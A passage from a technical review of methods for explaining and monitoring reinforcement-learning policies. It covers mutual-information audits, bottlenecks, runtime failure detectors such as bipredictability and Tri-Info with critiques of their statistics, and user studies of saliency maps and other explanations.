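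The audit also measured how much a teammate's history and current observation reveal about an agent's action, beyond what the agent's own history and observation reveal. This amount was positive in 26 scenarios. In the cooking game Overcooked, it was positive in 1 of 5 layouts of the original version and in 9 of 11 layouts of a second version, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that the measure works.

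The result is hard to interpret, though, because in theory the measure should always be 0. These agents act separately, so each action depends only on the agent's own observations, its memory and chance. Once the agent's observations and memory are known, the teammate's information can't help predict its action. A positive value must therefore come from an incomplete record of the agent's history or from estimation error. Tessera and colleagues approximate histories, and they acknowledge that their nearest-neighbour estimates are biased when histories are long. The measure may still indicate which games make teammates' behaviour hard for an agent to predict, but it doesn't prove that private information reached anyone.

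Another of their measures avoids this problem by leaving out the agent's current observation. It measures how much knowing a teammate's past reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action, given only the agent's own past. In one small task, a speaker that can't move observes the goal and sends three numbers to a listener that doesn't know it. The measure was higher in this task than in two similar ones, at more than 15% of the uncertainty in the action. This is better evidence, because the message gives the speaker a known way to affect the listener.

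All these results depend on a lenient test. Tessera and colleagues count a property as present if its value exceeds the average of the shuffled data, which pure noise would do roughly half the time. They also take the highest value over all agents and training methods. These choices make them cautious only about declaring a property absent. Their agents had finished training, but behaviour can also change during an episode. Since they shuffled actions within whole episodes, such changes could produce false positives of the kind that Papadopoulos and Psannis found.

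### Information inside the network

The same formulas apply to a network's internal activations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that consist of a policy network and a value network, which often share the layers that process the image. Garcin and colleagues gave each network its own layers and measured how the information in these layers, $Z$, differed from the shared version. The table gives their results for agents trained with the PPO algorithm on Procgen, a set of games with many generated levels.

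| What the layers contain information about | Policy's own layers | Value network's own layers |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy's layers kept less information about the level and almost none about which state follows which. Garcin and colleagues explain this using the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, it needs only two internal states, one for good parts and one for defective ones. An agent that also recognised the level could learn that a line with three objects is level 1, where it should reject the triangle. It would do well in training but fail on new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on this kind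 of failure that grows with $I(Z;L)$, the information the policy's layers hold about the level $L$.

These measures require access to the activations, and they show what information is available in a layer, not how later layers use it. The policy's own layers contained 37% more information about the return than the shared ones, but this doesn't prove that the return affected the choice of action. Testing that would require changing this information inside the network and observing the actions.

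### Limiting the bits a policy can use

An information bottleneck makes a number of bits part of the policy's training. InfoBot, which Goyal, Islam and colleagues introduced in 2019, used one to improve exploration in tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the information that a policy takes from its whole sequence of observations. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state $s_t$ into a partly random representation $z_t$, and the policy sees only $z_t$. A second network, $m$, predicts $z_t$ from the previous representation and action. The information cost of each step is

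$$\log \phi(z_t \mid s_t) - \log m(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

and training maximises the return while keeping the average total cost below a chosen limit. The cost is low when the prediction is good, so the policy pays mainly for what it could not have predicted. By the variational bound, the average cost is at least as high as the true mutual information.

The agent can save bits by using less information from its observations or by choosing situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed without collisions, policies with tight limits on bits overtook fewer cars and left more distance to the car in front. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres. An engineer can therefore see when such a policy depends most on its observations, but not which parts of them it uses.

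The method can retain much of a policy's performance. On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, it reached a return of 3,562, compared with about 530 for standard bottlenecks. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies with few bits will often earn less reward in training, which they think is probably unavoidable.

Explaining a policy with a bottleneck has the same weakness as other methods that retrain. The compressed driver hangs back where the original would overtake, so its bits don't explain the original. A bottleneck also wouldn't show whether policy B uses the obstacle or the red light. Both carry the same bit on B's road, so a new driver limited to 1 bit could learn to use either.

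### How much does one choice reveal about the outcome?

Mutual information can also help locate the decisions on which a result depends. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, apply it to language-model agents that carry out tasks in several steps, such as querying a database. They run the same task eight times and look for states that several runs reached. At each such state, they compute

$$I(\text{action};\text{outcome}) = H(\text{outcome}) - H(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action})$$

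where the outcome is the state in which the run ends, such as its final database query. They include only actions that at least two runs took.

Suppose all eight runs reach the same state, and four then open a table of orders while the other four open a table of customers. If every run ends with the same final query, the mutual information between the choice of table and the final query is 0 bits. If the runs that opened different tables end with different queries, it is 1 bit. The entropy of the action is 1 bit in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish a choice that matters from one that doesn't. Mutual information also works when all eight runs fail, as long as they fail in different ways.

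With only eight runs, the estimate would average 0.12 bits even if the outcome were a coin toss unrelated to the choice of table. Liu and colleagues recognise this bias and use the measure only to rank decisions. They send the highest-ranked ones to an expert, here a stronger language model, which writes advice for the agent. In one comparison, this raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for decisions chosen at random and 6.8 for those with the highest action entropy. But under their final procedure, the selection methods gave indistinguishable gains after one round of advice.

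The comparison is closer to an experiment than an ordinary log is, because the runs start from the same state and the agent chooses its action partly at random. But Liu and colleagues identify a state by the agent's current observation, whereas a language model also has the earlier steps in its context. In one run, the agent may have read a useful description of the database before reaching the shared state, and in another it may not. The description could affect both which table the agent opens and how well it writes the final query, so the two could be correlated even if the choice of table made no difference. Liu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. Someone could check by returning to the decision with the same context each time, forcing each action in turn and comparing the outcomes.

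## Can information measures reveal that a deployed policy is failing?

Anyone with a record of a policy's observations and actions can compute entropy and mutual information, even if they can't pause the policy for tests. This makes the measures attractive for monitoring a robot or car already in use. Two recent methods raise an alarm when such measures move away from their normal values or resemble the values seen in earlier failures.

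### Bipredictability

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *Beyond Reward*, propose a measure called bipredictability. If $S$ is the observation, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next observation, it is

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

The numerator is the number of bits that the observation and action together reveal about the next observation. The denominator is the sum of the three entropies.

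$P$ can't exceed 0.5. Mutual information is never larger than the entropy of either side, so the numerator is at most $H(S')$ and also at most $H(S)+H(A)$. These two bounds add up to the denominator, so the smaller one, and therefore the numerator, is at most half of it.

For example, suppose a lamp is on half the time, and at each step a coin toss decides whether somebody presses its switch. The lamp's state, the toss and the lamp's next state each have 1 bit of entropy. The state and the toss together determine the next state, so the numerator is 1 bit and $P$ is 1/3.

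Hafez and colleagues also compute the uncertainty that remains in each direction, and the difference between the two:

$$H_f = H(S' \mid S,A), \qquad H_b = H(S,A \mid S'), \qquad \Delta H = H_f - H_b$$

The forward uncertainty $H_f$ is 0 for the lamp. The backward uncertainty $H_b$ is 1 bit, because a lamp that is on now may have been on already, or somebody may have just switched it on. The asymmetry $\Delta H$ is therefore −1.

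Their monitor needs only the stream of observations and actions, without the reward or the network's internals. It works in four steps:

1. It sorts every number in the observations and actions into one of three bins of equal width, and combines the bins into symbols.
2. It counts the symbols in a window of 300 time steps and computes $P$, $H_f$, $H_b$ and $\Delta H$. It then moves the window forward by 50 steps and repeats the calculation.
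3. During a period of normal operation, it records the mean and standard deviation of each quantity.
4. After that, it raises an alarm if any of the four moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction.

### A test on a simulated runner

Hafez and colleagues tested the monitor on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 numbers in each observation and 6 in each action. They trained 21 agents, 11 with soft actor-critic and 10 with PPO, and then fixed their policies. In each trial, an agent ran for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a disturbance from the fifteenth episode onwards. The eight disturbances were three levels of noise in the actions, two levels of noise in the observations, two strengths of force on the torso, and a 10% increase in gravity. Testing every agent with every disturbance took 168 trials. For comparison, the researchers applied the same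 three-standard-deviation rule to the average reward in each window.

| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ | 73.2% | 74 |
| $H_f$ | 70.8% | 69 |
| $H_b$ | 69.6% | 75 |
| $\Delta H$ | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

The monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances and the reward detected 44.0%, but the monitor raises an alarm if any of its four signals does. Comparing single signals is fairer, and each information measure alone still detected about 70%. Combining the signals also shortens the delay, because the earliest of the four alarms counts. Even so, the monitor's delay of 42 windows is 2,100 time steps, or about two episodes.

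The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. In the agents trained with soft actor-critic, the disturbances shifted the information measures by about one standard deviation on average and the reward by 0.6. In the agents trained with PPO, all the signals shifted by about half a standard deviation, so the monitor did better there only because it pooled four signals.

The monitor's false alarm rate is unknown, which is a more serious problem. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the monitor on separate data without disturbances. They counted a trial as a detection if one signal left its normal range at any point in the roughly 700 windows after the disturbance began. This could also happen with a healthy agent.

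A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests how often false alarms would occur. If a signal follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of its values are more than three standard deviations from the mean. Counting only the 120 or so of the 700 windows that don't overlap, one signal would raise at least one false alarm in about 28% of healthy runs, and four independent signals would do so in about 73%. The second figure is too high because the four signals are related, but both are too low because they leave out the overlapping windows. Some of the 89.3% could therefore be false alarms that happened to come after a disturbance. So could some of the 44.0% for reward, though the problem is smaller with only one signal.

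Not every disturbance is a failure. Noise of 1% in the actions may hardly affect how fast the robot runs, in which case there is no reason for a reward-based monitor to raise an alarm. Hafez and colleagues see it as an advantage that their measure can respond to changes that never reduce the reward. This is useful if such changes are early signs of failure, but the experiment doesn't show that they are. It also doesn't compare the measure with a simpler method, such as checking whether each sensor's readings have become more variable, which might detect noisy observations just as well.

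The published figures also seem to include agents whose baselines the researchers considered unreliable. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* and say they excluded five of the 21 agents from the detection analysis because those agents' returns were unstable even before the disturbance. That would leave 128 trials, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number of trials out of 168, such as 150 for the pooled monitor and 74 for reward, and none matches a whole number out of 128.

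### Does a value of one third indicate agency?

Under normal conditions, the trained agents had a bipredictability of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Hafez and colleagues call the gap between this value and 0.5 "the informational cost of agency" and attribute it to actions that depend on observations. They contrast the agents with a double pendulum, which takes no actions and has a bipredictability of about 0.48.

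A few calculations, again not from the papers, show that other explanations are possible. In the lamp example, $P$ is exactly 1/3 even though the coin toss doesn't depend on the lamp. Policy B always responds to obstacles, but its $P$ is 0 if there is an obstacle in half the time steps, independently of the step before. The observation, the action and the next observation then each have 1 bit of entropy, but the first two give no information about the third.

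$P$ can also be 1/3 because the window contains too little data. Suppose no symbol occurs twice in 300 steps. The estimated distributions are then uniform, so $H(S)$, $H(A)$ and $H(S')$ are each $\log_2 300$, or 8.23 bits. Each pair of observation and action also occurs only once, so it appears to determine the next observation perfectly, and the mutual information is 8.23 bits too. $P$ is therefore 1/3 whatever the agent does.

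| Case | Does the action depend on the observation? | $H_f$ | $H_b$ | $\Delta H$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and coin toss | No | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Policy B with obstacles at random | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window without repeated symbols | Impossible to tell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

This artefact is possible, but it may not have occurred. HalfCheetah's 17 observed numbers, with three bins each, allow about 129 million combinations, far more than the 300 steps in a window. But Hafez and colleagues group the numbers by body part, which reduces the possible combinations, and a running robot repeats its movements, so many symbols may recur. Some symbols must have recurred, because the average $\Delta H$ under normal conditions was −0.56, and it would have been 0 if every symbol had been unique.

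The agents could still have been close to that extreme. If every observation-action pair in a window were unique, and the observations and actions each had 7.67 bits of entropy, $P$ would be 1/3 and $\Delta H$ would be −0.56, which match the published averages. Shuffling the next observations within each window and recomputing $P$ would be an easy check. If $P$ hardly changed, it would not be measuring a connection between actions and their results.

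A window without repeated symbols gives a value well below 0.5, so a baseline in that range could be an artefact of binning, contrary to what Hafez and colleagues argue. The pendulum has no actions, so $H(A)$ drops out of the denominator and unique symbols would give 0.5. An artefact could therefore also produce the same contrast between systems with and without actions.

The small spread between agents is another reason to check. Papadopoulos and Psannis measured the mutual information between observation and action in 100 identically configured runs, and it varied over nearly its whole possible range. They used a different measure in a much simpler game, but it would be surprising if 21 agents trained with two algorithms all had the same informational signature.

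Even if the value of 1/3 is an artefact, the monitor might still work, because it compares each agent only with its own past.

### What the asymmetry measures

*Beyond Reward* defines $\Delta H$ as $H_f - H_b$, so a negative value means that backward uncertainty is greater than forward uncertainty. Hafez and colleagues interpret the negative $\Delta H$ in that paper as meaning the opposite. The theory paper interprets the sign correctly.

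Both papers use $\Delta H$ to locate the source of a problem. According to *Beyond Reward*, a positive value points to the environment and a negative one to the agent. But the definitions of conditional entropy give

$$\Delta H = H(S') - H(S,A)$$

The next observations in a window are the same series as the observations, moved forward by one step. Only one of the 300 values differs, so within an episode $H(S')$ and $H(S)$ can differ by at most about 0.03 bits. This means that

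$$\Delta H \approx H(S) - H(S,A) = -H(A \mid S)$$

So the asymmetry is approximately minus the uncertainty about the action given the observation. It can't be clearly positive, however unpredictable the environment becomes. If gusts of wind made the robot's next position harder to predict without changing how the robot chose its actions, $H_f$ and $H_b$ would rise by nearly the same amount and $\Delta H$ would barely change.

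A sudden change in $\Delta H$ can still justify an alarm, because it shows that the agent's actions have become more or less predictable. But its sign can't show whether the agent or the environment is at fault. The pendulum's $\Delta H$ of almost exactly 0 doesn't confirm the theory either, because without actions the formula gives about that value for any system recorded in this way.

All three researchers behind *Beyond Reward* work at Semarx Research, the company developing the monitor. The paper cites three "independent validations", but its own researchers co-wrote all of them. No other group seems to have replicated the results.

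### Tri-Info

The closest evidence from another group is *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the failures of robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the monitoring problem is the same.

Yang and colleagues started with eight information measures, including $I(S,A;S')$, the numerator of bipredictability. They trained a small recurrent network to predict failure from each measure alone. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that the network flags and the share of successes that it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With the numerator of bipredictability as input, the network averaged 0.74 over several policies and tasks. This suggests that the numerator changes when a robot is failing, but it doesn't replicate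 the HalfCheetah result, because the network learned from labelled failures and its input wasn't divided by the total entropy.

The final method, Tri-Info, uses three of the eight:

- $H(A_t)$, which measures how varied the actions are.
- $I(A_t;A_{t+1})$, which measures how well each action predicts the next.
- $I(S_t,S_{t+1};A_t)$, which measures how much the change from one observation to the next reveals about the action.

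The third was almost perfectly correlated with the numerator of bipredictability, so the researchers didn't need both.

By default, Tri-Info computes these measures from the policy's internal activations over a window of 30 steps. A separate network first compresses the activations for each observation and each action to seven numbers, and nearest-neighbour methods then estimate the measures in bits. The estimates are crude because they use 29 samples in up to 21 dimensions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values are not meaningful and use only how they change during a run, which is more cautious than treating a particular value as a sign of agency.

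For each measure, a recurrent network learns from labelled runs to output a probability of failure. Tri-Info averages the three probabilities and raises an alarm if the average is higher than in nearly all successful runs at the same stage of the task.

Different failures change different measures. When the arm freezes, its actions become less varied and $H(A_t)$ falls. When it drifts away from its goal and moves erratically, $H(A_t)$ rises. In a "phantom grasp", the robot acts as if it were holding an object it never picked up, and $I(S_t,S_{t+1};A_t)$ falls because its movements no longer affect the object. The researchers confirmed these patterns in 20 failures of each kind, aligned at the moment of the alarm. Because the detector uses these same measures to raise the alarm, they would be expected to change at that moment. The differences between the three kinds are better evidence, since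 the researchers identified the kinds by annotating the runs.

### Does Tri-Info work on a new robot?

A detector that works only on the policy it was trained on would need a new set of failures for every robot. Yang and colleagues therefore compared detectors on both familiar and new policies. SAFE, one of the detectors compared with Tri-Info, classifies the policy's internal activations directly. STAC measures whether the policy's successive plans agree, and the version tested here uses the same kind of recurrent network as Tri-Info. The last column gives the best result in each row from four simple statistics, such as the distance between similar actions or the size of the change between consecutive actions.

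| Tested on | Tri-Info | SAFE | STAC with recurrent network | Best simple statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy and tasks, average of three | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| A new policy on the same simulated tasks | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The same type of policy on a real robot | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| A different type of policy on a real robot | 0.82 | Not applicable | 0.76 | 0.50 |

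On familiar policies, Tri-Info has no clear advantage. It did slightly worse than a simple measure of how spread out the actions are. On another test, which measures how often a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, SAFE reached 0.91 and Tri-Info 0.82.

Tri-Info did better on new policies. It was the only method in the table to stay well above chance in every row, even though the simple statistics had the advantage of being represented by the best one for each row. Part of this success comes from the compression step. The simple statistics in the table use the compressed activations, and they fell to or near chance on all three new policies without compression. Compression also raised SAFE's result in the second row from 0.50 to 0.81.

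Applying Tri-Info to a new robot requires recordings of its runs, but no labelled failures. Yang and colleagues trained a new compression network for each policy on all its unlabelled runs, including the ones they later used for testing, which a company could not do on the day it first deploys a robot.

Someone who has only a robot's logs can still use Tri-Info, provided that some of the runs are labeled as successes or failures. The researchers tested it using only the robot's movements and joint readings, without internal activations. On familiar policies, balanced accuracy was 0.880, compared with 0.881 using activations. When they transferred the detector to new policies, it was 0.794, compared with 0.865 using activations.

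Unlike Hafez and colleagues, Yang and colleagues report false alarms. With a low threshold, their detector raised its first alarm after 5.5% of the run on average, but it also flagged 42% of successful runs. With the highest threshold, it flagged 9% of successful runs and still caught 96% of failures, raising the first alarm after 16% of the run.

A 9% false-alarm rate can be high when failures are rare. In one of the paper's data sets, about 8% of runs failed. At these rates, 1,000 runs would include 80 failures and 920 successes. The detector would catch about 77 of the failures but also flag about 86 of the successes, so more than half of the alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if a person only has to look at a camera after each alarm, but not if each alarm stops a production line.

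### An alarm doesn't explain a decision

Tri-Info's three measures provide more information than a single failure score. If the actions have become less varied, an engineer knows to look for a frozen arm, not an erratic one. But the measures only describe how the behaviour changed and don't identify the cause. The arm may have frozen because something blocked the camera, the object was new to the policy or a joint was stuck.

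On policy B's usual road, a monitor that reads only logs can't distinguish policy B from a policy that brakes only for red lights. Suppose both cars move to a road where the light is sometimes red with nobody crossing. When that happens, policy B drives on and the other policy brakes. Both logs now contain combinations that never occurred before, so a monitor might well raise an alarm for both cars, although neither policy has changed. The engineer would learn from the alarms that the new road is different, but not whether each car brakes for the light or for people crossing.

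A monitor calibrated on the policy's own behavior also can't detect a fault that was already present during calibration. If the engineers calibrated it while policy B was driving on the new road, the baseline would include ignoring red lights, and fixing the policy might set off the alarm.

An alarm and an explanation can still work together. Ziegler and colleagues traced a robot's abnormal movements to a faulty sensor, but they evaluated their method only on robots they knew had a fault. A monitor could indicate when to run such a diagnosis, and the diagnosis could then suggest which sensor to repair.

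## Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

An explanation can correctly identify what determines a policy's actions without enabling its reader to predict them. The Crafter benchmark used a language model as the reader, so its results don't show how well people would do. Researchers seldom test people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study. Existing user studies give little support for saliency maps.

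### What researchers ask participants to do

Most studies use one or more of four tasks.

| Task | Example with a braking policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the car brake here? | Common sense may be enough to guess the answer |
| Describe the strategy | What makes the car brake? | People can't always put what they know into words |
| Choose between agents | Which of these two cars is safer? | With two agents, a guess is right half the time |
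| Rate the explanation | Did it help you understand the car? | People can answer without knowing anything about the policy |

The wording of a prediction task affects what it measures. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asks participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A correct answer may show only that the participant understood the explanation, which could still be wrong about the agent.

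To show that an explanation helps, a study needs a control group that receives none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. Many studies have no such group and only compare one explanation with another.

Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of understanding because they mostly measure whether an explanation seems plausible. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test results.

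### Early experiments with games

In 2018, Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people. These maps show how much each object affects the value of the chosen action. Participants watched a five-second clip of Ms Pacman and judged whether three saliency maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the maps contained recognisable information about the game.

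Participants then watched new clips and predicted Pacman's next move. Half also saw three saliency maps from the end of each clip, and the other half saw screenshots of the same moments. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points. The maps also replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, so the map group had less information about the walls and which object was which.

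Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars. These bars require an agent that estimates a separate return $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

For example, a car's expected rewards might be −1 for lost time and 0 for collisions if it brakes, and 2 for time gained and −5 for collisions if it drives on. The totals are −1 and −3, so the car brakes, and the bars show that the risk of a collision is the reason.

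The study had 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI. Each saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, and saw any explanation only after answering. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

Only the group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The reward bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent, which predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars.

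Better descriptions did not reliably go with better predictions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and didn't improve during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. The researchers suspect that two displays were too much to take in. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

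In 2021, Huber, Weitz, André and Amir combined saliency maps with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that summarises an agent's behaviour by picking out important moments. In its original form, the importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If braking is worth 2 and driving on is worth −8, the gap is 10, so the summary is likely to include that moment. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the saliency maps in the earlier study were hard to interpret and did little to help people understand the agents.

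Septon and colleagues therefore replaced the maps with reward bars. They asked participants which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as speed or keeping to the right. Participants answered more accurately with the bars in a highway simulator (127 people) and in Pacman (159 people). Video summaries of important moments improved accuracy only in Pacman. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, which nearly display the answer. People who saw the bars were still no more satisfied than people who saw the video summaries.

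*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested counterfactuals, which are altered states in which the agent would have acted differently. Its method searches a simulator for a state that the agent could reach in a few steps and in which it would probably take the other action. The paper compared this method with an older one that uses a neural network to generate altered states directly.

Of the 153 people recruited, 121 passed the attention checks. The agents played a grid game where the goal was to shoot a dragon. For each of two agents, participants studied ten decisions with counterfactuals and then predicted ten more without them. The group shown RACCER's counterfactuals was right 76.2% of the time and the other group 70.9%, a difference of about one answer in 20. Participants also chose which of the two agents better suited a given purpose, such as finishing quickly. The RACCER group was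 right in 53% of cases and the other group in 59%, but this difference was not significant.

The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it doesn't show whether either method was better than none. The older method's explanations were often false. In a separate test in the same game, the agent took the predicted action in only 58% of that method's altered states, compared with all of RACCER's. People may therefore have predicted better with RACCER because its counterfactuals were more often true, rather than because they were easy to reach.

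### Can people work out an agent's goal?

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four Ms Pacman agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. In each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation and had to identify which of the four goals the agent had.

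| Explanation | Correct answers | How well it helped, rated by participants (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% of answers right, and participants' accuracy with the saliency map was too close to that to count as better or worse. For each of the four goals, the most common answer with the map was wrong. Participants were still confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with the map, but only 24% of those were correct.

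The ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. Participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they were right far more often with the video. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy was second highest with that explanation.

This test is somewhat unfair to SARFA, which explains why an agent prefers one action and isn't meant to reveal a long-term goal. The video's advantage also needs careful interpretation, because the video shows what the agent went on to do. Any clip of the agent playing might have helped as much, but the study didn't test this. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

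### What happens when the map is correct?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated both a classifier and its explanations, so they could control the accuracy of the maps they showed participants. This let them separate errors in the maps from errors in how people read them. The study is only indirect evidence about policies, because the classifier doesn't act in an environment.

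The researchers showed 200 people irregular curves, each with a peak or a valley that determined its class. A heat map marked where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heat map so that it only partly covered the feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

| Overlap between heat map and feature | Correct predictions |
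|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% or 55% overlap than with a perfect map, but the difference between 85% and 100% overlap could be due to chance. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no noticeable difference to users.

Of the 51 people who had a perfect map, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly, but many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The other 11 may have learned it without being able to describe it, so studies that rely only on people's descriptions could underestimate what they have learned.

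In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy mainly in the group with perfect maps, and only weakly to moderately there. The ratings were therefore least informative when the maps were wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Training agents to look where people look

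If people misread an agent's maps, one response is to train the agent so that its maps match what people expect. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a network on game frames in which people had labelled the important objects. This network then supplies labels while the agent learns to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{rl}} + \psi L_{\text{expl}}$$

where $L_{\text{rl}}$ is the usual training loss, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures the mismatch between the agent's attention and the labels, and $\psi$ sets how much the mismatch counts. In five of six Atari games, the resulting agent earned more than an ordinary PPO agent after the same amount of training, and in Pong it did about as well.

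Ji and colleagues then showed 30 people explanations from four methods in three games. More than 70% preferred the new method in each game. The researchers also compared the objects that most participants considered important with those that most thought the agent was focusing on. For the new method, the two sets were identical in Pong and Space Invaders and overlapped by two thirds in Battle Zone.

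The study didn't ask participants to predict an agent's actions, and its comparison favoured the new method in two ways. When participants were asked which explanation they preferred, one criterion was whether it linked regions to named concepts, which gradient and blurring maps don't do. The researchers also told participants which objects they had trained the new agent to focus on, and then asked where it was focusing. According to the published percentages, a gradient map also achieved perfect agreement in Pong.

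Better agreement doesn't have to reduce faithfulness. The training changes the policy as well as the map, so the agent may really come to rely on the objects that people consider important. Ji and colleagues argue that their explanations are faithful by design, because the probability of action $i$ in frame $x$ depends on the attention weights:

$$\Pr(i \mid x) = \text{softmax}_i\Big(\sum_c \beta_{c,i}\,\gamma_c(x)\Big)$$

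Here $\gamma_c(x)$ is the attention to concept $c$, such as the ball, averaged over the whole picture, and $\beta_{c,i}$ is a learned number for how strongly that concept favours action $i$.

But this formula also implies a conflict between agreement and faithfulness, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the map matches the labels perfectly and the ball covers one of 336 patches. The average attention to the ball is 1/336 whether the ball is at the top of the screen or the bottom, so the agent can't use the ball's position to decide which way to move. Since the agent plays Pong well, the ball's position must affect the action through differences between the map and the labels. Someone who sees the ball in the right colour would probably overlook the small differences that determine the move.

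A map that matches what people consider important could also hide something the agent uses. When participants viewed blurring maps of Pong, 68% thought the agent was focusing on the scoreboard, but only 11% considered the scoreboard important. Only 7% thought the new agent was focusing there. This is an improvement if the new agent ignores the score. But if the score still affects its actions, as it did for the Amidar agents in an earlier experiment, the map matches people's views better while representing the agent less faithfully. Ji and colleagues support their claim of faithfulness with proofs about the architecture, not by changing objects and observing what the trained agent does.

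### Unfaithful maps that help and faithful maps that mislead

A map that highlights the red light is unfaithful to policy B, but a passenger who trusts the map will still predict every stop correctly on the usual road, where red lights and obstacles always appear together. The passenger will first predict wrongly when the light is red and the road is clear.

A faithful map can mislead because it shows what a policy responds to but not how it responds. Suppose the Ms Pacman agent whose goal is to lose a life heads for the nearest ghost. A map that highlights the ghost is correct, but most people would conclude that the agent is trying to avoid it. Towers and colleagues think a similar mismatch explains their participants' consistent errors, because the features that matter to a network may differ from those people consider important for the same goal.

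Prediction tasks can reveal both problems if they include situations in which the obvious guess is wrong. One of Iyer and colleagues' clips ended at a point where Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people shown screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry. Of those shown saliency maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down.

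## What can be learned from queries alone, and what needs more access?

A car company may let a regulator test its driving policy in different situations but refuse to hand over the network. The regulator can then use only some explanation methods, and those support only certain kinds of statement.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Lowest access level | Architecture needed | Computing cost | What it tells you |
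|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Logs | None | Very low: counting records | How well a signal predicts the action on average |
| Conditional Shapley values | Logs | None | Doubles with each feature if exact | How much knowing a feature changes the predicted action |
| Training a readable copy (distillation) | Logs | None | Training one small model | A rule that approximates the policy |
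| Hiding one feature at a time | Queries | None | Hundreds of queries per image | How the output changes without the feature |
| Searching for states with the same action | Queries | None, but inputs must be discrete | One query per state searched | Which changes alter the action and which don't |
| Reachable counterfactuals | Simulator | None | 35 to 191 seconds each in one test | A situation the agent could reach in which it would act differently |
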